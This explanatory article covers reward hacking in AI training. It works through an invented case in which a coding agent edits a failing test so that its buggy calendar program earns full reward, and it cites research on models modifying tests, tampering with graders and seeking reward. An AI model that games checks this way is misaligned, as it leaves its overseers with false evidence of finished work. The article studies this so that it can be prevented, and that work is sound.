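# Why AI training rewards bad actions, and why this is hard to prevent

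## What it means to reward an AI system for a bad action

Developers train AI language models partly by having them attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This is reinforcement learning (RL), and the score is the reward. The reward stands in for the developers' judgement, and it can be wrong. When a model cheats, deceives or does damage in an attempt that scores well, training makes that behaviour more likely. Researchers mostly discuss this as "reward hacking", though that term covers only part of the problem.

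The simplest case involves a coding agent, which is a language model with software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. Suppose the agent's task is to fix a small program that calculates how many days a month has. The program returns 28 for February 2024, a leap year, and a test in the same folder checks that the answer is 29. The agent tries to repair the calculation and fails, then changes the expected answer in the test file to 28. The training software runs the test, which now passes, and gives the attempt the same full reward as a proper repair, even though the program still has the bug.

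The calendar program is invented, but real models have behaved this way. In November 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, recounted that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had seen models raise their scores by modifying tests or scoring code. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) lists modifying or deleting tests among the known ways to get a reward without doing the task. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) calls this "test-oracle tampering", where the oracle is whatever decides that an answer is correct. Tampering works only if the training software runs the copy of the test that the agent could reach. In the Qwen Team's training environment, which it had already hardened against several kinds of cheating, attempts that tampered with the oracle passed less often than the average attempt. This may also be because the model tampered mostly where it was already failing.

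### How a bug fix becomes a number

Coding tasks of this kind usually start from real repairs to public software. The Qwen Team takes a change that a project has accepted, separates the bug fix from the added tests, and restores the project to its state before the fix. A script then runs the tests and returns pass or fail. The task is used in training only if the script returns fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one.

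This check confirms only that the script can tell two versions of the program apart, and a model in training will submit many others. The check also does not guarantee that the tests match the instruction. In one task from a physics library, the instruction described an import error, but the tests checked unrelated physics calculations.

Whatever assigns the reward is called the *grader*. Here it is the script, but it can also be a person, a reward model (explained below) or another AI model. A *rollout* or *trajectory* is one complete attempt, including every step the model took. A script that checks only the final files gives an *outcome reward*. A *process reward* would score the intermediate steps, and could in principle penalize the agent for opening the test file.

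### The stages of training

RL comes late in a model's training. After pretraining, the usual order is supervised fine-tuning, then training a reward model, then RL. This order goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The result is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. These probabilities reflect what people write, good and bad, and developers have not yet trained the model to favor the outputs they want.

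*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers that people have usually written or chosen. Training pushes down this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the example answer, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. The policy is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights, so $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the example's token at position $t$. $\mathbb{E}_t$ averages over all positions. A token with probability 0.9 contributes about 0.1 to the average, and one with probability 0.01 contributes about 4.6, so the largest corrections are made where the model would have written something else. SFT can also teach a bad action, but only when the examples contain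 one.

A *reward model* is a second model, which developers train to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. They collect comparisons instead of marks out of ten because people find it hard to give consistent absolute scores, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI study of the method. The comparison loss is:

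$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

For a prompt $x$, $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The reward model, with weights $\phi$, gives an answer $y$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the collected comparisons. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model of choice. In that model, as described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ is $e^{r_w}/(e^{r_w}+e^{r_l})$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the two scores. Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{r_w}$ gives $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. (Ziegler and colleagues showed people four options at a time, which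 needs a slightly longer formula based on the same principle.) The data record which answer the person chose but not why, so a reward model can learn to reward any feature that tends to go along with being chosen.

In the RL stage the model makes its own attempts. The aim is to find the weights $\theta$ that maximise:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

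Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training prompts, $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the attempt $y$ now comes from the policy itself, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The rest of the formula is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before RL, and is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence. For a single attempt, the penalty is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the attempt has become. Ziegler and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for summarising news articles. With that value, an answer that RL has made ten times as likely loses about 0.23 points.

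The penalty was meant mainly to keep the text coherent and to keep the policy near the kind of output on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. Without it, a model rewarded for positive sentiment produced strings like "easily easily easily!"

When the reward $r$ comes from human judgements, usually through a reward model, the method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). When it comes from an automatic check, such as running a test suite or comparing with a known answer, the method is called *RL from verifiable rewards* (RLVR). RLVR tasks like the calendar program need no reward model.

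The RL objective contains no example answer, so whatever the developers want has to reach the model through the reward term $r$. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write $r^\star$ for what developers want and $\tilde{r}$ for the reward they can compute. Training uses only $\tilde{r}$, a *proxy*, or measurable stand-in, for the real goal. For the edited test, $\tilde{r}$ is 1 and $r^\star$ is 0 or lower, and training will reinforce the edit just as it would reinforce a real solution. Gui makes this point about any behaviour that satisfies the reward but violates its intent. The KL penalty doesn't fix this. It penalizes distance from the old model, so it penalizes a clever honest repair that the old model would rarely have found as much as an equally unusual cheat.

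### What counts as a rewarded bad action

A *rewarded bad action* is an action that the developers would reject if they understood it, but which scores higher than the acceptable alternatives.

The words "if they understood it" matter because developers often don't see the action, or see it and misunderstand it. The words also mean that an action isn't bad just because it surprises developers. A model may repair a bug in a way no engineer expected, but the repair isn't a bad action if the engineers would be happy with it once someone explained it.

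Training can only compare attempts that the model actually makes. A correct repair of the calendar program would have earned full marks, the same as the edited test. But if the model can't find that repair, its acceptable options are an honest attempt that fails and a plain report that it could not fix the bug. Both score 0, while the edited test scores 1. On an easier bug, where honest attempts also pass, editing the test has no such advantage. The same flaw in a grader can therefore do little harm on easy tasks and a lot on hard ones.

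The definition leaves out the model's motives, and it doesn't require that the grader made a mistake. Both omissions are deliberate, because writers on this subject often conflate four things that can occur separately.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

A *false positive* is an error in grading: the grader scores a bad or failed attempt as a success. The model need not have done anything underhand. Suppose the agent repairs the calendar program in good faith by treating every fourth year as a leap year. The test looks only at 2024, so it passes, and the program is now wrong for 2100. (The opposite error, a false negative, penalises a correct solution.)

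*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader or the task instead of doing what the developers intended. The edited test is an example. The Qwen Team treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive in which the agent actively exploits a weakness, whereas ordinary false positives come from gaps in the tests. If an agent looks up the project's original fix and pastes it in, the code is correct and should pass the tests, but it is a mistake to count the attempt as successful debugging. A grader that sees only the final files cannot detect the copying.

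Sources differ on which borderline cases count as reward hacking. *AI Safety 101*, an introductory text, uses a separate term, "reward tampering", for interference with the reward process itself, which would include the edited test. Wang and colleagues count tampering as one level of reward hacking. They also report a stricter formal definition, by Skalse and colleagues, under which hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy lowers expected performance on the true goal. Under that definition, a model that occasionally edits a test while its work improves overall would not count as reward hacking. The looser definition is more useful for asking what a particular reward teaches.

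*Reward-seeking* means that a model chooses its behaviour because of what it believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which someone asks a model, partway through its training, for a random odd number. Next to the request is a stray block of data with a reference to a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should give an even number, and answers 4.

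Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. A model may hack out of a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests "skip", without reasoning about graders. A reward-seeking model will do honest work as long as it believes its grader rewards honest work. However, Højmark and colleagues think that models with sophisticated, general hacks are more likely to be reward-seekers as well.

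In the remaining case, the grader correctly identifies the harm but rewards the action anyway because of its instructions. For example, a grader might be instructed to score only task completion. It would give full marks to an agent that finished the job, even after recognizing that the agent had done so by breaking a promise to its supervisor. For their experiments, Højmark and colleagues wrote fictional documents about a very similar grader.

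The nearest real case is an accident that Ziegler and colleagues describe. Their human labellers had followed instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. Then a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, so the worst-rated text earned the highest reward. This would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. The model soon wrote explicit text in reply to any opening, however innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The accident shows that accurate ratings don't protect against rewarding bad actions if the code reverses those ratings before they reach the model.

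These problems need different remedies. A test with more dates would catch the leap-year error, and locking the test file would prevent the edit. Neither would help when a grader correctly follows a bad instruction. A reward-seeking model might behave well only while it predicts that someone will check.

### Why it keeps happening

No developer intends to reward a model for editing a test, so the question is why graders still score such actions higher than the honest attempts the model is capable of, and why developers who know this do not stop rewarding them.

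Developers could try to stop rewarding bad actions in several ways. They could give up RL and return to example answers, but they would lose the abilities that RL adds beyond what people can demonstrate. They could have a person read every attempt, but training uses too many attempts for that. Even in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained their policy on 2 million attempts and had at most 60,000 human comparisons for the reward model. Or developers could keep RL with automatic graders and fix each flaw as they find it.

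Sources disagree about how far that last course can go. NIST says developers must prevent reward hacking by designing training tasks carefully, which suggests that enough care might prevent it. The Qwen Team calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective, and argues that graders will have to keep changing for as long as models improve. The team also reports that a monitor checking the model's steps removed most of the cheating it could detect. This is good evidence that developers can reward far fewer bad actions than they do by default. It is weaker evidence about the cheating the monitor did not detect, which is what would test whether reward hacking is inevitable.

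## Why developers moved from supervised learning to reinforcement learning

Developers who worry about rewarding bad actions could train only on example answers, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no grader for the model to exploit. Developers still use SFT, but since 2017 they have shifted more and more training to reinforcement learning (RL). Good examples are expensive, rarely exceed the skill of the people who write them, and prepare a model poorly for long tasks in which it makes mistakes.

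### What imitation offers

To choose a token, a model computes a number $z_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities. For one position in an example, the slope of the SFT loss with respect to each number is:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}}{\partial z_k} = \pi_\theta(k) - \mathbf{1}[k = y_t]$$

The last term is 1 for the example's own token $y_t$ and 0 for every other token. Training moves each $z_k$ in the direction opposite to its slope. If the model gives the example's token a probability of 0.2 and a rival token 0.7, the slopes are −0.8 and +0.7, so training raises $z_k$ for the example's token and lowers it for the rival. At that position, training pushes the model only towards the answer that somebody chose for the example.

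If every example for the calendar program shows an honest repair, no update directly raises the probability of editing the test. New behaviour can still appear on other prompts, because the updates change weights that the model also uses for them. Developers can also read the examples before training starts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek on a model that relies heavily on RL, lists this link between behaviour and inspectable data as one advantage of SFT.

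### Where imitation falls short

The first problem is cost, because people have to write the examples. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the resulting demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from existing public collections of language tasks. On requests from real customers, the results were slightly worse than with the 13,000 purpose-made demonstrations.

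Judging answers takes less labour per data point than writing them. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs for training the reward model. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts, for which nobody had to write or rank answers.

The second problem is that a model trained to copy people tends to end up near their level. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that human examples limit a model's performance and keep it from finding better ways of reasoning that people don't use. The paper adds that people's written solutions leave out steps, especially the checks they made along the way. Those steps are then missing from the examples the model learns to copy.

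The cap on imitation depends on the demonstrator. DeepSeek later used outputs from its RL-trained model to train several smaller models by imitation, and they outperformed the ordinary versions of the same models. But DeepSeek first had to build the better demonstrator, and it used RL to do so.

The third problem is that small errors compound. Consider a task with $H$ steps, each worth up to one point, and a model that departs from the expert's action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on how far such a model can fall short of an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the limit, up to a constant factor, as:

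$$\text{expected shortfall} \;\lesssim\; \min\{H,\ \varepsilon H^2\}$$

The square appears because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. A mistake at step $t$ has probability of about $\varepsilon$ and can cost all the remaining $H-t+1$ points. Adding this up over the whole task gives:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon\,(H-t+1) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2} \;\le\; \varepsilon H^2$$

Here is what this means for a model that errs once in a thousand steps ($\varepsilon = 0.001$):

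| Steps in the task | Points lost if the model recovers at once | Points lost if one error ruins every step from then on | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

A model that recovers immediately from each mistake makes ten times as many errors on a task ten times as long, but one that never recovers makes about ninety times as many when the task grows from 10 steps to 100. Demonstrations contribute to this problem because they seldom show how to recover from situations that an expert would have avoided. According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), Ross and Bagnell also showed that no better guarantee exists for plain imitation, though their proof left open whether other ways of learning from demonstrations could do better.

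RL trains a model on its own attempts, including its mistakes, so the model can in principle learn to recover from them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that this standard argument applies to language models, because a model writing an answer can only add tokens and cannot take back a bad one. The objection seems weaker for coding agents, which can reopen a file and undo an edit, and for models that write out long reasoning, which can notice an error in an earlier line and start again from there.

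### From video games to InstructGPT

RL needs a reward for every attempt. In 2017, systems learning Atari games and simulated robot tasks needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to score directly. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an alternative. The researchers asked people to compare samples of behaviour, trained a reward model on the answers and used that model to score everything else, aiming to cut human feedback by several orders of magnitude.

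*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined demonstrations with comparisons. This method did better than imitation alone in 7 of 9 games and exceeded human performance in 2, without access to the games' own scores. This was early evidence that a system trained with a learned reward could outperform its demonstrators. The paper also reports cases of reward hacking.

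After OpenAI's 2019 experiments with GPT-2, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. The team started with a model trained by SFT on existing summaries. They could then repeat the cycle of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and running RL, using new comparisons of the latest policy's summaries each time.

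InstructGPT extended this from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask for. In 85% of comparisons, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3. The figure was 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Labellers even preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

These figures measure the combined effect of SFT and RL, since GPT-3 had gone through neither, although people often cite them as evidence for RLHF. The evidence for RL on its own comes from how labellers ranked the models. They put the RLHF models first, then the SFT model, then GPT-3 with a good prompt, and plain GPT-3 last. Labellers who had produced none of the training data ranked them similarly. So people did prefer the RLHF models to models trained only on demonstrations, though by less than the figures suggest.

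### DeepSeek-R1 and rewards without human judges

For several years, developers used reinforcement learning (RL) on language models mainly to train them from human feedback (RLHF). *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) credits OpenAI's o1 model with first showing that RL could produce reasoning on a large scale. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 and published its method. Its main experiments used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

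DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by skipping SFT and applying RL directly to its pretrained model, because the researchers suspected that human examples would narrow the range of solutions the model tried. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program checked each attempt by comparing its final answer with the known one or running its code against test cases. Attempts earned one reward for being correct and another, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers, but neither reward depended on how the model reasoned.

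On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from many attempts. Both final scores are well above the average human competitor's. The model also began to write much longer solutions, check its own work and try alternative approaches, although no one had given it examples of these behaviors during the RL stage. At one point, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased as it went back over earlier steps.

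R1-Zero learned to reason partly through imitation, because pretraining teaches a model to imitate a vast amount of text. DeepSeek says that this text included a good deal of worked mathematics and code. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. According to DeepSeek, pretraining enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, and RL then picked out the good ones.

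R1-Zero was also unpleasant to use. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and its training had done little for writing or general questions. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore returned to the pretrained model and alternated between the two methods:

1. SFT on thousands of examples with readable, conversational reasoning.
2. RL on reasoning tasks with automatic checks, plus a reward for staying in one language.
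3. SFT on about 800,000 examples, a figure given in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Many were the stage 2 model's own best attempts, and DeepSeek mixed in examples of writing and other general tasks.
4. RL on all kinds of tasks, with automatic checks for reasoning and reward models for the rest. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because more led to reward hacking.

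*DeepSeek-R1* gives scores after each stage, here in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | User preference (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 15.6 | – | – |
| R1-Zero (RL only) | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after stage 1 (SFT) | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 after stage 2 (RL) | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after stage 3 (SFT) | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 after stage 4 (RL) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

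R1-Zero, trained with RL alone, was excellent at mathematics but a poor assistant. Imitation helped with mathematics more than R1-Zero's results suggest, since the stage 1 examples alone raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. The final R1 beat R1-Zero on AIME by only about two points, but it was much better at following instructions and pleasing users.

The recipe also requires answers that a program can check. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) points out that tasks with such answers are a narrow subset of what people want from language models. A request may contain several requirements, and a response may meet only some of them. DeepSeek likewise says that scaling up pure RL is an open problem for tasks such as writing, which lack a reliable reward.

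### Why RL helps when it adds no information

In RLHF, every score in the RL stage derives from comparisons that the developers already had. Processing those comparisons can lose information but cannot add any, a result known in information theory as the data-processing inequality. It would therefore seem simpler and better to train the policy directly on the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

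Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the two routes lead to the same model. Any policy can double as a reward model if an answer's score is the logarithm of its probability:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

If RL maximises a reward $r$ plus a bonus for varied output, which here replaces the KL penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. For the reward above, $e^{r_\pi(x,y)}$ is $\pi(y \mid x)$, so RL returns the same policy, $\pi$. If reward models and policies can express the same preferences, and training always finds the best fit, training a reward model first has no benefit.

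In practice, reinforcement learning helps a lot. One experiment compared two ways of training a model to summarise Reddit posts, using the same starting model, human comparisons and training algorithm for both. One version learned directly from the comparisons. For the other, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and training used the top and bottom summaries as a new comparison. The second version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, as judged by another AI model. The gap stayed about the same with fewer human comparisons.

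They then tested several explanations for the gap. Longer training did not explain it, since both versions trained for the same number of steps. Training on more of the model's own summaries did not explain it either, since almost tripling the training set barely changed the result.

The remaining explanation is that judging an answer can be easier than producing one. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. A judge only has to learn to check that a route reaches the goal without going through a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every square. A reward model can therefore learn a simple rule from few comparisons. RL then searches only the policies that are best under some simple rule, which is a much smaller set than all possible policies. On this account, RL adds no information but makes better use of what the comparisons contain.

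If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. The researchers created two such cases. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, so there was hardly anything to plan, and the advantage shrank to about one point. In the second, the reward counted how many words a summary shared, in order, with one particular human summary. The advantage disappeared in this case, where a judge would have to know the human summary and anyone who knew it could write it out.

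These tests are well designed because the explanation could have failed them. But they cover only one kind of task and fairly small models, and the training method was a simplified relative of the RL that developers use for their main products. The paper claims only to have found less evidence against this explanation than against its rivals. It predicts that RL will have a larger advantage on long tasks with many steps, but does not test this.

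The same gap helps explain why RL can reward bad actions. A judge that is simpler than the task is easy to build and learn, but likely to leave out some of the task's requirements. The calendar test is far easier to write than a correct calendar program, but it checks only one year.

### When demonstrations do nearly all the work

RL does not always add much. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, asked how much RL contributes once a model has learned from good demonstrations. They wrote a program that generates broken configurations for AI training runs, and the model had to diagnose each fault and correct the settings. Another program graded the answers, with partial credit.

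SFT on 1,200 perfect answers raised the untrained model's score on the harder tasks from 30.9 to 82.8 out of 100. RL after SFT added 0.22 points on the tasks preselected for the comparison, and the 95% confidence interval (−0.06 to 0.51) includes zero. On tasks with unfamiliar wording and settings, RL after SFT added 0.33 points, with an interval just above zero. RL without SFT added only 1.6 points on the harder tasks and 3.0 on the unfamiliar ones.

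Sagtani and Garg suggest a possible reason, which they have not tested directly. Their RL method, which DeepSeek also used, learns from differences between attempts at the same task, so it can't learn from a group of attempts that all score the same. After SFT, the model tended to make the same mistake every time. On 95 of the 160 harder tasks that it had not fully solved, its three test attempts received identical scores.

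The study was very small, using one model with 3 billion weights, one training run for each method and one family of synthetic tasks, at a total computing cost of $8.69. Its RL stage lasted 60 steps and produced 7,680 attempts, while R1-Zero's lasted 10,400 steps and produced about 5.3 million. The demonstrations were also as good as possible, because the program that wrote the tasks supplied the answers. The study limits its claim to this scale and setting.

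The result is therefore consistent with DeepSeek's. When perfect examples are easy to produce and cover the whole task, SFT leaves little for RL to improve. Developers turn to RL especially when nobody can supply such examples. The study is still a reason to distrust reports that compare a finished model only with its untrained version. On the unfamiliar tasks, that comparison would show a gain of 51.8 points from SFT and RL together, but 51.5 of those points came from SFT.

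### Supervised learning was never immune

Models can learn to exploit flaws under supervised learning as well as RL, as a medical study shows. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used supervised learning, with a label for every image.

The X-rays came from two American institutions: Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where only 1.2% did. A classifier could therefore do well by identifying where an image came from. The researchers measured performance by the chance that a classifier ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Ranking the images by hospital alone scored 0.861.

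The classifier trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from the first two. One clue was a small metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

That network shows only that the information was available. Another experiment suggests that the pneumonia classifier used it. The researchers built training sets of equal size that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the classifier scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, its score on images from the two hospitals rose to 0.899 and its Indiana score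 fell to 0.641. The better the hospital predicted the disease, the more the classifier seems to have relied on it. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain otherwise.

This could have happened even if every label was correct. A label gives the right answer but not the reason for it, so a model can learn to rely on any feature that predicts the answer. Testing on more images from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the shortcut worked there too. Sagtani and Garg nearly had a similar problem. In an early version of their tasks, stray data in the prompt revealed the answers, so a crude keyword rule got a perfect score. They fixed the leak before training. If they had missed it, their perfect demonstrations could have taught the model to look for keywords.

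### What changed

Both methods can teach a model to rely on the wrong thing, but they differ in where the reinforced behaviour comes from. In SFT on human examples, a person has written or selected every answer that training makes more likely. When labellers compare outputs for a reward model, the model writes the answers, but a person still reads them. In the RL stage, the model writes the attempts and the grader scores them, often without anyone seeing them, so RL can reward actions that no person has demonstrated or seen.

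R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts could each run to tens of thousands of tokens, so no team could have read them all. The reward depended only on the answer and the format, which let the model find ways of reasoning that its developers had not demonstrated. The model could also have found a way to fool the checker, and it would have received the same reward.

You can't reliably tell from a method's name whether a person has checked the examples it trains on. Stage 3 of DeepSeek's recipe was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but many of its examples were the model's own attempts, which DeepSeek had filtered for quality. If such a filter misses a cheat, the next round of SFT will train the model on it as a correct example.

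RL also gives a model more ways to go wrong. The pneumonia classifier could rely on the wrong part of an image, but it could only estimate how likely each diagnosis was, not change the labels. A coding agent can sometimes edit the test that decides its reward, and training then makes that action more likely, even though nobody put it in a dataset.

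## How one rewarded action becomes a habit

During training, a coding agent develops a habit of editing tests through many small changes to its weights, and a single rewarded attempt contributes only a little. The size of that contribution depends on how the model's other attempts at the same task scored, so the same cheat can become common quickly on one set of tasks and slowly on another.

### One update, step by step

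The model makes several attempts at a task, and the grader scores them. The training software compares each score with a baseline, usually the average score for that task. If an attempt scored above the baseline, the software changes the weights so that every token in it becomes more likely in the same context. If it scored below, every token becomes less likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the change for one attempt as:

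$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \;\approx\; \big(r(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the policy's average reward, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the slope with respect to each weight, so the left side is the direction in which the average reward rises fastest. The attempt $y$ has $|y|$ tokens, and $b(x)$ is the baseline for the prompt $x$. The attempt's *advantage* is its score minus the baseline.

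The formula follows from a short calculation. The average reward is the sum of every possible attempt's reward times its probability, and the slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. Therefore:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\;=\;\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The right side is an average over the model's own attempts, so the software can estimate it from a sample. Subtracting a baseline leaves this average unchanged, because the probabilities of all attempts always add up to 1, but it makes the estimate less noisy.

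The reward appears in these formulas only as a multiplier, so when the agent passes by editing the test, the effect is the same as when it passes by fixing the program.

The update is closely related to SFT. At each position, it changes the number $z_k$ behind each token's probability in proportion to:

$$A\,\big(\mathbf{1}[k=y_t]-\pi_\theta(k)\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage. If $A$ is 1, this is exactly the correction that SFT would make if the attempt were an example answer. RL thus treats an above-average attempt as a demonstration, and gives it more weight the further it scored above the average.

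*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the version of this method that DeepSeek later used for R1. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), typically trains a second network about as large as the policy to estimate the baseline. GRPO saves that expense by having the model make $G$ attempts at the same question and using their average. The advantage of attempt $i$ is:

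$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The standard deviation, std, measures how widely the group's scores vary. When the reward depends only on the outcome, every token in the attempt receives the same $A_i$. GRPO also includes a KL penalty and a limit on how far repeated updates on the same attempts can usefully move each token's probability.

### Two groups of eight attempts

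Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the calendar program, and only one passes, by editing the test. The average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The attempt that cheated gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about +2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38. Training therefore makes the seven failures less likely, and these may include a careful repair with one mistake and a plain report that the model could not fix the bug.

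If four attempts pass honestly, one passes by editing the test and three fail, the average reward is 0.625. Each of the five passes, including the cheat, gets an advantage of about +0.77, and each failure gets about −1.29. Training still reinforces the cheat, but its advantage is less than a third of what it was in the first group.

If a fraction $p$ of the group passes, each pass gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. For a group of eight:

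| Attempts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

These figures use a standard deviation computed by dividing by the number of attempts. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention. Many statistics programs divide by one fewer, which would give the lone cheat +2.47.

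A large advantage for a rare success is useful when the success is honest, because the model learns a lot from the one time it solved a hard problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), another textbook, describes a proposal to stop dividing by the standard deviation, and notes that this would give less weight to questions with only a few correct answers. The change would also reduce the boost for rare cheats, but the cheat would still get +0.875 in the first group and +0.375 in the second.

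Honest successes also compete with the cheat. Imagine a much simplified policy with only three options: an honest repair with probability $h$, a test edit with probability $c$, and a failure. If each option has its own adjustable number, the policy-gradient update changes the ratio of edits to repairs at this rate, where $\tau$ is training time:

$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\log\frac{c}{h}=(c-h)(1-c-h)$$

The last factor is the probability of failure, so the sign depends on whether $c$ or $h$ is larger. Training increases the advantage of whichever way of passing is already more common. In the second group of eight, honest repairs outnumber edits four to one, and that ratio would grow. The first group has no honest repairs to compete with the edits. Real models are more complicated, because the same weights produce both kinds of attempt, but the calculation shows why being able to solve a task sometimes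 gives a model some protection against learning to cheat.

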